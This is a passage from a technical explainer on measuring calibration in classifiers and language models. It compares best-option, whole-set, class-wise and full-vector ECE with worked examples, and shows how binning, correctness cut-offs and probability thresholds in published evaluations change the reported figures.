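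Changing the bins reverses some rankings but not others, because a ranking holds when the differences between the models are larger than the shifts the bins cause. These shifts were often 0.01 to 0.03 in the checks on language models. Those checks also applied the same binning rule to everything they compared, whereas figures from different papers may use different rules. If one paper reported an ECE of 0.082 for GPT-5.2 with equal-width bins and another reported 0.078 for Llama 4 Maverick with equal-mass bins, a reader comparing the two would wrongly conclude that Llama 4 Maverick was better calibrated. GPT-5.2 has the lower ECE under either rule when both models are scored the same way.

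## What is the difference between calibrating the best option and calibrating the whole answer set?

Best-option ECE measures calibration using only the probability of the model's top-ranked option, while whole-set ECE uses the probability of every option. If a model gives 0.91 to option B and 0.03 to each of A, C and D, best-option ECE uses only the 0.91. Whole-set ECE also uses the three probabilities of 0.03, so it also measures whether options with that probability are right about 3% of the time.

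Low probabilities can affect decisions. Kumar and colleagues imagine a diagnosis system that gives a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of one of a long list of other conditions. Her doctor might well order more tests because of the 10%, but best-option ECE would check only the 50%.

### The two formulas

Suppose there are N questions with K options each. Let p_ij be the model's probability for option j of question i, scaled so that the K probabilities for each question sum to one. Best-option ECE keeps only the highest probability for each question and applies the earlier ECE formula to these N predictions. The accuracy of a bin is the share of its questions where the top-ranked option is correct.

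Whole-set ECE puts all N × K probabilities into the bins together:

$$\text{whole-set ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|S_m|}{NK}\,\bigl|\text{freq}(S_m)-\text{conf}(S_m)\bigr|$$

S_m is the set of question-option pairs whose probability falls in bin m, freq(S_m) is the share of those options that are right, and conf(S_m) is their mean probability. A test of 1,000 questions with four options each gives 4,000 predictions. Both formulas need a fixed list of options, and the second assumes that the evaluator hasn't dropped the small probabilities.

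The probabilities a model assigns to a question's K options sum to one, and exactly one option is right. Across the whole answer set, the mean probability and the fraction of options that are right are therefore both 1/K, however bad the model is. If a model is overconfident about its first choices, it must be underconfident about the other options by the same total amount. With a single bin, these errors cancel and whole-set ECE is always zero.

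An option with a probability above 0.5 must be the model's first choice, because the probabilities of two such options would add up to more than 1. Any bin entirely above 0.5 therefore holds the same predictions in both versions and has the same point on a reliability diagram. The versions differ in the lower bins and in the weight each bin gets.

### Why overconfidence looks smaller on the whole set

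Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions and always gives a probability of 0.91 to its first choice and 0.03 to each of the others. The first choice is right 70 times, and each of the others is right 10 times.

Best-option ECE is 0.91 − 0.70 = 0.21. For whole-set ECE, there are 400 predictions:

| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Frequency | Gap | Weight | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
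| 0.91 | 100 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.0525 |
| 0.03 | 300 | 30 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.75 | 0.0525 |
| Total | 400 | 100 | 0.25 | | 1.00 | **0.105** |

For the same model and answers, whole-set ECE is exactly half of best-option ECE. The first choices make up only a quarter of the predictions, and the gap for the other three quarters is only a third as large.

The same calculation works for any number of options. Let the first choice have confidence c and accuracy a, and let g = |a − c| be its gap. Each of the other K − 1 options has confidence (1 − c)/(K − 1) and is right with frequency (1 − a)/(K − 1), so its gap is g/(K − 1). Then

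$$\text{whole-set ECE}=\frac{1}{K}\,g+\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{g}{K-1}=\frac{2g}{K}$$

The two versions give the same ECE when each question has two options. With more options, whole-set ECE is smaller. For a best-option gap of 0.21, it is 0.105 with four options, 0.042 with ten and 0.0042 with a hundred. So a model that is equally overconfident on two tests will appear better calibrated by whole-set ECE on the test with more options per question.

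The formula assumes that the model has the same confidence in its first choice on every question, that it spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other options, and that the bins separate the first choice from those options. The distribution of missed answers among the other options matters when their confidences differ, but here they all have the same confidence and share a bin, so it has no effect.

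The formula still holds with several confidence levels if the model is overconfident at all of them. But if it is overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others, its errors on the low-probability options can cancel. Suppose that on half the questions the model gives its first choice a confidence of 0.91 and is right 81% of the time, and on the other half it gives its first choice 0.79 and is right 89% of the time. Best-option ECE with ten equal-width bins is 0.10. The other options have confidences of 0.03 and 0.07, so they all fall in the lowest bin, where mean confidence and frequency are both 0.05. Only the first choices contribute to whole-set ECE, which is 0.025 instead of the 0.05 the formula predicts.

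Errors can also cancel when the first and second choices share a bin. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.38, 0.32, 0.15 and 0.15, and they are right 28%, 42%, 15% and 15% of the time. Best-option ECE is 0.10. In a bin from 0.3 to 0.4, the overconfidence in the first choice cancels the underconfidence in the second, so whole-set ECE is zero. If the two choices were in separate bins, whole-set ECE would be 0.05.

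The two versions also have different maximum values. A model that always gives probability 1 to a wrong option has the highest possible ECE in both. Its best-option ECE is 1. Its whole-set ECE is 2/K, where K is the number of options per question, because it has a gap of 1 on two options, the one it chose and the right one, and no gap on the rest. With four options, whole-set ECE therefore ranges from 0 to 0.5.

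Scoring the whole answer set lowers the ECE but doesn't make overconfidence easier to detect. The 4,000 predictions from 1,000 questions aren't independent, because each question has only one right answer. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 0.91 to every first choice and 0.03 to each of the other options, chance alone produces an expected ECE of about 0.007 for the best option and about 0.0036 for the whole set. Scoring the whole set therefore halves the noise, but it also halves the measured overconfidence.

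### Passing one test and failing the other

Whole-set ECE can also be higher than best-option ECE. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to its first choice, 0.4 to its second and 0 to each of the remaining two options. On 300 questions, the first choice is right 180 times, and each of the other three options is right 40 times.

| Option | Confidence | Predictions | Right | Frequency | Gap | Weight × gap |
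|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 300 | 180 | 0.600 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Second | 0.4 | 300 | 40 | 0.133 | 0.267 | 0.067 |
| Third and fourth | 0 | 600 | 80 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.067 |
| Total | | 1,200 | 300 | 0.250 | | **0.133** |

Best-option ECE is zero, and whole-set ECE is about 0.133. The model's probabilities would work well for a user who only wants to know how far to trust its first choice. But ruling out every option with zero probability would discard the right answer to 80 of the 300 questions.

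When all questions have the same ranked probabilities and each probability has its own bin, 2g/K is the smallest possible whole-set ECE. The gaps of the other options must offset the first choice's gap, so their absolute values add up to at least g. The total exceeds g if some of these options are overconfident and others underconfident, as in this example.

This minimum no longer applies when the probabilities vary between questions. Imagine a test that is half history and half science:

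| | First choice | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History, probability | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| History, share right | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Science, probability | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Science, share right | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.00 |

Options with probability 0.35 are right 45% of the time in history and 25% in science, which averages 35%. Options with probability 0.25 are right 15% of the time in history and 35% in science, which averages 25%. The other probabilities exactly match how often their options are right. Whole-set ECE is therefore zero, even with a separate bin for every value. Best-option ECE is 0.05, because the first choices in history are underconfident by 0.10 and make up half of the questions. Neither version is an upper limit for the other, and a zero on one doesn't guarantee a zero on the other.

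The difference also affects attempts to recalibrate a model. Temperature scaling raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. In the example with 0.91 and 0.03, a temperature of about 1.75 turns the probabilities into 0.70 and 0.10, and both errors disappear. In the example with 0.6 and 0.4, no temperature helps, because the two zeros stay at zero and any change to the other two probabilities makes best-option ECE worse without lowering whole-set ECE.

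Kumar and colleagues cite a similar case with real classifiers. Temperature scaling gave better best-option calibration than vector scaling, which adjusts each class separately, but did worse on a measure that covers every class. An evaluator who reported only one version would have recommended a different method depending on which version they chose.

### Stricter definitions

Pooling all the options can hide errors that depend on the label. Class-wise calibration checks each label separately, so that among all questions where the model gives option A a probability of 0.3, A should be right 30% of the time, and likewise for B, C and D. The class-wise ECE is the average over the K labels:

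$$\text{class-wise ECE}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|S_{m,j}|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{freq}(S_{m,j})-\text{conf}(S_{m,j})\bigr|$$

S_{m,j} is the set of questions where the probability of label j falls in bin m. Whole-set ECE merges these sets across labels before taking the absolute value. With the same bin boundaries, it can therefore never be higher than class-wise ECE, just as merging bins can never raise ECE.

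Kadavath and colleagues found a label-specific error of this kind in a 52-billion-parameter language model. They replaced option D in MMLU questions with "none of the above" and plotted calibration for D alone. Calibration was much worse than in the original questions because the model was strongly biased against choosing "none of the above". The error would have been harder to see if they had pooled the results for D with those for A, B and C.

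The meaning of a class-wise error depends on the labels. In a diagnosis system, each label is a disease, and a doctor needs to know if the system overestimates the probability of a particular disease. In MMLU, each label is a letter that only marks an answer's position in the list, so a class-wise error usually reflects a bias toward some positions.

Conditioning on the label also makes best-option calibration stricter. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, describe a patient who is told that she has disease D with a confidence of 0.6. Best-option calibration guarantees only that 60% of patients with a confidence of 0.6 have whichever disease the model named for them. She wants to know what fraction of the patients told "disease D, 0.6" have disease D.

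In their example, half of the patients hear "disease 1" and half "disease 2", all with a confidence of 0.6. The first diagnosis is right 20% of the time, and the second is always right. The average accuracy is 60%, which matches the confidence, so ordinary best-option ECE is zero. If the evaluator calculates the gap for each diagnosis separately, both gaps are 0.4, and so is the label-conditioned ECE. Splitting the predictions by label cannot lower the error.

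Gupta and Ramdas call the label-conditioned version "top-label ECE", but Kumar and colleagues use "top-label calibration error" for a measure that does not condition on which label the model ranked first. A "top-label" error reported in a paper may therefore refer to either measure.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Gupta and Ramdas found that label-conditioned ECE was often two to three times the ordinary best-option ECE. In one network's bin from 0.5 to 0.6, overall accuracy was close to the mean confidence of 0.545, but accuracy was about 0.2 when the network predicted one class and about 0.9 when it predicted another. Nearly 92% of the images were in the top bin, so the other bins held few images per class, and noise probably explains some of the increase. But in the top bin, one class also had a gap of about 0.05 between confidence and accuracy, compared with 0.01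 overall. This class accounted for roughly 8% of all test images, so chance is unlikely to explain its gap.

The strictest definition, canonical calibration, conditions on the full probability vector q = (q₁, …, q_K):

$$P(Y=j \mid p(X)=q)=q_j \quad \text{for every option } j \text{ and every vector } q$$

Gruber and Bach (2024), in *Optimizing Estimators of Squared Calibration Errors in Classification*, illustrate full-vector calibration with 100 patients who all receive the same prediction: 0.7 for no tumour, 0.2 for a benign tumour and 0.1 for a malignant one. It requires that about 70 of them have no tumour, 20 a benign one and 10 a malignant one, and outcomes must match every other prediction the model makes in the same way. A model that meets this standard also meets all the weaker definitions of calibration.

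Few tests have enough questions to check full-vector calibration. If an evaluator rounds every probability to the nearest tenth, three options allow 66 different vectors that sum to one, four allow 286, five allow 1,001 and ten allow 92,378. A test with 1,000 four-option questions has an average of 3.5 questions per vector. Gupta and Ramdas consider full-vector calibration infeasible to achieve or verify even with four or five classes.

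An evaluator can use data from questions with similar vectors, but then has to decide how similar they must be. Gruber and Bach treat this as a prediction problem. They split the evaluation data, fit and tune competing estimators of the squared calibration error on one part, and compare them on another. This helps an evaluator choose between estimators, but it doesn't add information about vectors that rarely occur.

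All five definitions can be compared on the same invented models. A fourth model shows the effect of labels. It gives 0.70 to its top choice and 0.10 to each other option, and picks every letter equally often. It is right 90% of the time when it picks A or B, and 50% when it picks C or D. When it is wrong, each of the other three letters is equally likely to be right. In the other three examples, the order of the options is random, so errors don't depend on the letter. The full-vector figure is the absolute gap averaged over the four options.

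| Model | Best option | Best option, by label | Whole set | Class-wise | Full vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 on the first choice, right 70% of the time | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 on the first two choices | 0 | 0 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| History and science | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0 | 0 | 0.050 |
| Accuracy depends on the letter | 0 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.067 | 0.100 |

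The letter-dependent model has no error on either main version, but its confidence of 0.70 is wrong by 0.20 whatever letter it picks. In the first row, the strictest definition gives a lower number than the plain best-option version because it averages over four options, three of which have small gaps. Adding the gaps instead of averaging them would give 0.42. A stricter definition is therefore harder to satisfy perfectly, but it doesn't always produce a higher number.

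### What published papers compute

Papers on language models use both versions, sometimes in the same paper. For their calibration charts, Kadavath and colleagues put the probabilities of all options, right and wrong, into ten bins of equal size. For ECE they use only the top prediction, following what they believe is the convention in the literature. They note that this gives a larger ECE than using all options would. We would expect that for models whose errors resemble the example with 0.91 and 0.03, but the example with 0.6 and 0.4 shows that it isn't always true.

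The first calibration figure in their paper shows a whole-set chart next to a plot of best-option ECE, so readers can't calculate the plotted ECE from the chart. The charts also give little detail about high confidences, because with four options at most a quarter of all probabilities can exceed 0.5. At most three of the ten bins can therefore contain probabilities above 0.5.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022) compares language models on many tasks. It defines ECE using the model's "top probability" and puts equal numbers of predictions in each bin. (The formula it prints for the estimate would let opposite errors cancel because it lacks absolute-value signs, but this is presumably a slip, since the definition above it has them.) The best-option version suits a collection of tasks with different numbers of options. HELM includes film reviews with two options, positive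 and negative, and science questions with four. If a model were overconfident by 0.10 in its best option on both tasks, whole-set ECE would be 0.10 for the reviews but only about 0.05 for the science questions.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains what may be the best-known calibration plots of a language model. They show GPT-4's calibration on a subset of MMLU before and after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and behave as its developers want. According to the caption, the bins cover the model's confidence in each of the A, B, C and D choices, so the plots show calibration of the whole answer set. The ECE printed on the plots is 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after.

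The caption describes the bins but not the ECE calculation. If OpenAI computed ECE from the plotted bins, the figures are whole-set values. For a model that spreads its remaining probability evenly, best-option ECE would then be twice the printed values, or 0.014 and 0.148. This conversion is rough, because real probabilities vary between questions and some errors may not show up in the bins. But a reader who compared the printed 0.074 with a best-option ECE of 0.10 from another paper could easily pick the wrong model as better calibrated.

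The comparison between the two plots is much more reliable, because both use the same questions and method, and the tenfold rise in ECE is far too large for the doubling to matter. In 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense still cite OpenAI's result as evidence that post-training harms calibration. They attribute part of the harm to the conversational format, because instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own than when it comes from the user.

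*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) plotted only the probability of the selected answer. On practice questions for the United States medical licensing exam, answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while answers to which its predecessor, GPT-3.5, gave a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. Because these probabilities are above 0.5, a whole-set plot with the same bin boundaries would show the same points, but an ECE calculated from the whole plot would differ.

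Some recent papers report two versions together. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, track best-option and class-wise ECE through the training stages of a Llama 3.1 model. They attribute the worse calibration to preference training, which rewards a model for producing the answers people prefer. They argue that this trains the model to put nearly all its probability on one response, and that it then does the same on multiple-choice questions, whether or not the chosen option is right. The result resembles the example with 0.91 and 0.03, where the two versions of ECE move together.

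Further training on question-and-answer data from the relevant field, with a penalty for miscalibration where necessary, cut ECE across several models from a range of 14.22% to 20.10% to a range of 2.39% to 6.51%. Xiao and colleagues also prove that a model whose probabilities match the true distribution of right answers has zero error on both the best-option and whole-answer-set versions of ECE.

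*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) also reports best-option and class-wise ECE for multiple-choice questions, and uses a different measure when there is no list of options. Reporting both kinds of ECE shows whether a calibration fix has improved only the best option's calibration. Neither is the pooled whole-set version that OpenAI seems to have used, so the paper's figures may not be comparable with the GPT-4 plots.

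### When the answer set is the whole vocabulary

A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary that may contain more than a hundred thousand entries. This vocabulary is also a fixed answer set, and the right answer is the token that comes next in a real text. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) measures language model calibration with the best-option version, using 21 equal-width bins, and notes that this version ignores the calibration of lower-probability predictions.

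Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Full-ECE* that the lower probabilities matter more in text generation than in ordinary classification. The software usually draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so a token with a probability of 0.05 will appear about one time in twenty, even though it is never the most likely option.

Class-wise ECE covers these tokens but needs enough examples of each. In a test set of 5,000 sentences, Liu and colleagues found that 30% of the tokens in the vocabulary didn't occur and another 41% occurred at most ten times. Their Full-ECE puts the probabilities of all tokens in the same bins, as whole-set ECE does with the probabilities of a question's options.

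The number of options K greatly affects whole-set ECE. Suppose a model gives its first-choice token a probability of 0.91, that token is right 70% of the time, and 99,999 other tokens share the remaining probability evenly. Best-option ECE is 0.21, as before. Whole-set ECE is 2 × 0.21/100,000, or 0.0000042, which is so small that it hides the model's severe overconfidence.

The formula that Liu and colleagues print avoids this because it divides by the number of predicted positions N instead of by N × K:

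$$\text{Full-ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|S_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{freq}(S_m)-\text{conf}(S_m)\bigr|$$

The result is K times whole-set ECE, or 0.42 in this example. The weights add up to K instead of one, so Full-ECE is not an average gap, and its maximum is 2. A Full-ECE of 0.42 therefore doesn't mean the model's probabilities are wrong by 42 percentage points.

The printed formula also differs from the idea behind it. Liu and colleagues define Full-ECE by imagining that one token is drawn from the model's distribution, with that token's probability as the confidence. Each token should then count in proportion to its probability. The first choice would have a weight of 0.91 and a gap of 0.21, and all the other tokens together would have a weight of 0.09 and a gap close to zero, so the error would be about 0.19. The same predictions can therefore yield 0.0000042, 0.19 or 0.42, depending on how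 the evaluator weights the tokens.

Ten equal-width bins are also too coarse to show much about rare tokens. At most nine tokens can have a probability above 0.1 at any position, so nearly the entire vocabulary falls into the lowest bin. If a model gives 0.05 to a token whose true probability is 0.01, and 0.01 to another whose true probability is 0.05, the two errors cancel in that bin. Full-ECE includes every token, but it detects such errors only if the bins are narrow enough to separate the two predictions.

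To support Full-ECE, Liu and colleagues varied the number of bins from 5 to 500 for two models, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. The standard deviation of Full-ECE was about 8% of its mean for both models, compared with 41% and 45% for class-wise ECE. Pooling makes the result less sensitive to the number of bins. But a stable measure can still miss errors, and some of this stability may arise because so many tokens have probabilities near zero and stay grouped when the number of bins changes.

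In the other experiment, Full-ECE with ten bins fell steadily as the 7-billion-parameter model Baichuan 2 trained on more data. The researchers count this in the measure's favour because they expect a good metric to improve as a model becomes more capable. That is a questionable test of a calibration measure. We would expect a steady fall if calibration improved during training, but ECE also depends partly on accuracy, so the curve alone can't show that calibration improved.

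## Which thresholds enter the calculation, and what happens when they are tuned?

The only thresholds in the ECE formula are the bin boundaries. Its inputs are a confidence for each prediction and a record of whether the prediction was right, and evaluators often use other thresholds to produce these inputs. They may use one to decide whether a partial match counts as right, to turn a score into a label, or to exclude small probabilities from the calculation. Moving any of these thresholds can change the ECE even though the model's output stays the same.

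An evaluator can fix a threshold before seeing the evaluation data, or tune it by choosing the value that gives the best score on some data.

### What counts as a right answer

A free-text answer may only partly match the reference answer. Evaluators often give each answer a similarity score from 0 to 1 and count it as right if the score reaches a cut-off. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, all with confidence 0.8. If 80 of them pass a word-overlap cut-off of 0.3 and 60 pass a cut-off of 0.5, the ECE is 0 with the lower cut-off and 0.20 with the higher one.

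The cut-off can also reverse the ranking of two models. If a second model gives the same 100 answers with confidence 0.6, its ECE is 0.20 with the lower cut-off and 0 with the higher one. A lower cut-off therefore favours the more confident model.

Word overlap is a crude test of whether an answer is right. A common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference. The score is usually the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words in that sequence and the share of the reference's words in it. If the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital is Paris", the shares are 1/4 and 1, so the score is 0.4 and the right answer fails a cut-off of 0.5. If the reference is "the Treaty of Versailles" and the model answers "the Treaty of Paris", both shares are 3/4, so the wrong answer passes with a score of 0.75.

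*SAFER* (2025), which studies how to filter a model's sampled answers, uses a default ROUGE-L cut-off of 0.3 because right answers to open questions can have many wordings. It also tries two other checks. One accepts an answer if a classifier finds that the answer and the reference imply each other, and the other prompts a small language model to reply "Correct" or "Wrong". *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) also uses a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to mark answers as right or wrong before computing ECE. A language-model judge removes the numerical cut-off, but it must still accept or reject partly right answers, and the evaluator can't easily see or vary how strict it is.

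Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that existing calibration measures work wherever "a standard threshold" can make correctness binary. It is doubtful that word overlap has such a threshold. In *Uncertainty in Language Models*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested how much the threshold matters by having GPT-3.5 Turbo answer 11,322 trivia questions. They used ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score, to decide which answers were right, and compared several measures of the model's uncertainty by AUROC. One was negative log-likelihood, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the answer it wrote. It did worse than the other measures at thresholds below 0.2 and better than all of them at thresholds above 0.8. Huang and colleagues saw no principled way to choose between these thresholds.

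The cut-off matters more when many answers have middling scores. In another test, the model wrote titles for research papers from their abstracts. Its ROUGE-L scores were less concentrated near 0 and 1 than on the trivia questions, so moving the cut-off could reclassify more answers. Huang and colleagues plot AUROC rather than ECE, but the cut-off can change both because both are calculated from answers labelled right or wrong.

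### Doing without a correctness cut-off

Huang and colleagues propose a measure that uses the similarity scores directly. Their rank-calibration error (RCE) tests whether answers with lower uncertainty have higher similarity scores on average:

$$\text{RCE}=E_U\,\bigl|\,P_{U'}(\text{reg}(U')\ge \text{reg}(U))-P_{U'}(U'\le U)\,\bigr|$$

U and U′ are the uncertainties of two random answers, and reg(u) is the mean similarity score of answers with uncertainty u. In practice, the evaluator sorts answers into equal-mass bins by uncertainty and, for each bin, compares the share of other bins whose similarity is at least as high with the share whose uncertainty is at least as low.

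Suppose four bins, in order of rising uncertainty, have mean similarities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2. The first and last bins have no gap because their ranks by similarity match their ranks by uncertainty. For the second bin, two of the other three bins have higher similarity but only one has lower uncertainty, so the gap is 1/3. The third bin also has a gap of 1/3. The RCE is the average of the four gaps, about 0.17.

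This removes the cut-off but no longer tests whether confidence is accurate as a probability. Halving every confidence leaves the RCE unchanged, although it may greatly change the ECE. Huang and colleagues prove that a confidence measure can have any combination of RCE and ECE values above 0 and up to 0.5. They therefore offer RCE as a supplement to ECE.

The result also depends on how the evaluator scores similarity. When similarity was computed from a neural network's representation of the text, Llama 2 Chat's negative log-likelihood on one set of trivia answers had an RCE of 0.014, and a measure of disagreement among its sampled answers had an RCE of 0.025. With METEOR, a word-matching score, the figures were 0.049 and 0.035, which reverses the order.

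### Cut-offs based on human ratings

An evaluator can instead choose the cut-off that best agrees with human judgement. Virk, Devanbu and Ahmed (2024), in *Enhancing Trust in LLM-Generated Code Summaries with Calibrated Confidence Scores*, did this using 210 short summaries of Java code, each already rated by three people. They counted a summary as acceptable if its raters, on average, at least agreed that it was similar to the human-written one. They then tried cut-offs in steps of 0.01 on several similarity scores to find those that best matched these judgements.

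The "optimal" cut-off was the one with the highest F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted summaries that people also accepted, and recall is the share of summaries acceptable to people that the cut-off accepted. The optimal cut-off was 0.49 on BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts using a neural network. The search also produced a strict cut-off of 0.89 on BERTScore, which favours precision, and a lenient cut-off of 0.80 on a different score, SentenceBERT, which favours recall.

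Virk and colleagues then applied the three cut-offs to new summaries of 5,000 pieces of Java code and 5,000 of Python. They recalibrated the confidences separately for each cut-off. These are the results for Java with their more detailed prompt:

| Model | Cut-off | Share accepted | ECE | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 70B | Optimal F1 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| CodeLlama 70B | Strict | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
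| CodeLlama 70B | Lenient | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | Optimal F1 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | Strict | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | Lenient | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

The skill score is the proportion by which a model's Brier score improves on that of a forecaster who always states the overall success rate. It changes a lot with the cut-off. ECE hardly changes, mostly because the recalibration adjusts confidence to match the probability of passing whichever cut-off is in use.

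Without recalibration, the effect would probably be large. With a simpler prompt and the optimal-F1 cut-off, CodeLlama's raw confidences for Java had an ECE of 0.31 and a success rate of 0.26. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was about 0.57. If the success rate then fell to 0.06, the ECE would rise to about 0.51.

A very strict cut-off can also make a low ECE meaningless. Almost none of GPT-3.5 Turbo's Python summaries passed the strict cut-off, and after recalibration its ECE was 0.00. A model can get an ECE this low by giving every summary a confidence near zero. GPT-3.5 Turbo's skill score was zero, so its confidences were no better than the overall success rate at predicting which summaries would pass.

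These cut-offs are more defensible than a conventional figure such as 0.3 because they are based on human ratings. But the ratings cover only 210 Java summaries, and Virk and colleagues also apply the cut-offs to Python, where readers might set them differently.

### The cut-off between true and false

In a true/false task, the model gives each statement a score for "true", and a cut-off, usually 0.5, turns the score into a label. Suppose 100 statements all have a score of 0.6, and 30 of them are true. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model labels every statement "true" and is right 30% of the time. If the evaluator tunes the cut-off to 0.7 to maximize accuracy, every label becomes "false" and accuracy rises to 70%.

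The effect on ECE depends on which number the software records as the confidence:

| Cut-off | Label | Confidence recorded | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | True | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | False | 0.4, the probability of "false" | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | False | 0.6, the original score | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The gap of 0.10 is wrong because the software compared the accuracy of "false" with the probability of "true". A score of 0.6 for "true" means a probability of 0.4 for "false". The mistake can also make a good model look worse. If 60 of the 100 statements were true, the scores would be perfectly calibrated, but the software would report a gap of 0.20.

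If the confidence is always that of the chosen label, the cut-off can't change the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy for a group of statements with the same score. Switching the label turns the confidence p into 1 − p and the accuracy a into 1 − a, so the gap only changes sign. Needing to tune the cut-off can be a sign of miscalibration, because 0.5 is already the best cut-off for accuracy when the probabilities are calibrated. Other goals, such as a high F1, can require a different cut-off even then.

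An evaluator can avoid the label cut-off by comparing the score for "true" with the share of statements that are true. Naeini and colleagues used this method in the original definition of ECE. In the example, the score is 0.6 and the share is 0.30, so the gap is 0.30 whatever labels the model gives.

TorchMetrics, a software library for evaluating models, uses this method for two-label tasks, as the worked example on its *Calibration Error* page shows. The page's text instead calls the measure "top-label" and defines it with the accuracy of the top prediction. In the example, two negative cases score 0.25 each, and three positive cases score 0.55, 0.75 and 0.75. With two bins, the reported ECE is 0.29, the RMS error is 0.2918 and the maximum error is 0.3167.

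These results fit only the comparison of scores with the share of positives. The lower bin has a mean score of 0.25 and no positives, so its gap is 0.25. The upper bin has a mean score of 0.683 and only positives, so its gap is 0.317. The weighted average of the two gaps, which is the ECE, is 0.29. If the software used the confidence in the chosen label, the five confidences would be 0.75, 0.75, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.75, all in the upper bin, and all three measures would be 0.29. The ECE is therefore the same under both methods, but the other two measures differ and can be used to tell which method the software uses.

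The same library uses the top-ranked label when the evaluator sets the task to "multiclass", and the two settings can give different ECEs for the same true/false data. Suppose 50 statements have a score of 0.8 and 90% of them are true, while another 50 have a score of 0.2 and 30% of them are true. The binary setting puts the two groups in separate bins and gives an ECE of 0.10. The multiclass setting puts all 100 statements in one bin, because each top-ranked label has a confidence of 0.8. These labels are right for 90% of the first group and 70% of the second, which averages to 80%, so the ECE is zero.

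### Leaving out small probabilities

When an evaluator scores every option in the answer set, most of the probabilities may be close to zero. Nixon and colleagues studied this problem with adaptive calibration error (ACE), which checks each class separately in bins with equal numbers of predictions:

$$\text{ACE}=\frac{1}{KR}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bigl|\text{freq}(r,k)-\text{conf}(r,k)\bigr|$$

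K is the number of classes and R is the number of bins per class. For the predictions in bin r of class k, conf(r,k) is the mean probability given to class k, and freq(r,k) is the fraction for which class k is correct. With ten equally common classes, an accurate and confident classifier gives any one class a probability near zero for about 90% of the images, so about nine in ten bins hold only tiny probabilities. If conf and freq differ by 0.20 in the remaining bins and by almost zero in the others, ACE is about 0.02.

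Nixon and colleagues' thresholded version, TACE, uses the same formula but includes only probabilities above a cut-off ε, such as 0.01 or 0.001. It still includes second and third choices with substantial probabilities, which best-option ECE ignores. They fix the cut-off rather than choosing it to minimise the error.

The choice of ε can determine whether the result resembles whole-set or best-option ECE. In the earlier four-option example, the model gives 0.91 to its first choice and 0.03 to each other option, and whole-set ECE is 0.105. Setting ε to 0.01 leaves this unchanged, but setting it to 0.05 removes all the 0.03 probabilities. Only the first choices remain, and ECE rises to 0.21, the best-option value. TACE gives the same two figures if the errors don't depend on the option's letter and there is no sampling noise.

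This calculation divides by the number of probabilities that remain. If the software divided by the original 400 probabilities instead of the remaining 100, it would report an error of 0.0525, which is lower than the error before the cut-off. The ACE formula avoids this problem because it averages over newly formed bins.

Small probabilities may matter most, as with an unlikely but dangerous disease. Nixon and colleagues acknowledge that, for rare events, the difference between 0.01 and 0.001 can matter more than the difference between 0.3 and 0.301. Removing small probabilities keeps them from diluting the other errors, but it also removes any evidence about how accurate they are.

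Even a cut-off of 0.01 changed the ranking of recalibration methods in Nixon and colleagues' experiment with small photographs in ten classes. They ranked eight methods under 32 versions of calibration error, two of which, ACE and TACE, differ only in the cut-off. Isotonic regression ranked last under ACE and third under TACE, while temperature scaling fell from third to seventh. The top two methods stayed the same. The published ranking doesn't show how far apart the methods were, so some of these changes may reflect very small differences in error. The same cut-off should not affect best-option measures, since the highest of ten probabilities that sum to one is at least 0.1. Seven of the eight pairs of such measures gave identical rankings with and without it, and in the eighth only the sixth and seventh methods swapped places.

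### Calibration at one cut-off

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use a much simpler measure of calibration in a mathematical account of why models produce false statements. They consider a finite set of plausible texts, some valid and some containing errors. Let p(x) be the probability of text x in the training distribution, which they assume to be free of errors, and let p̂(x) be the model's probability for the same text. If E is the set of texts with errors and |E| is their number, the measure is

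$$\delta=\bigl|\hat p(A)-p(A)\bigr|,\qquad A=\{x:\hat p(x)>1/|E|\}$$

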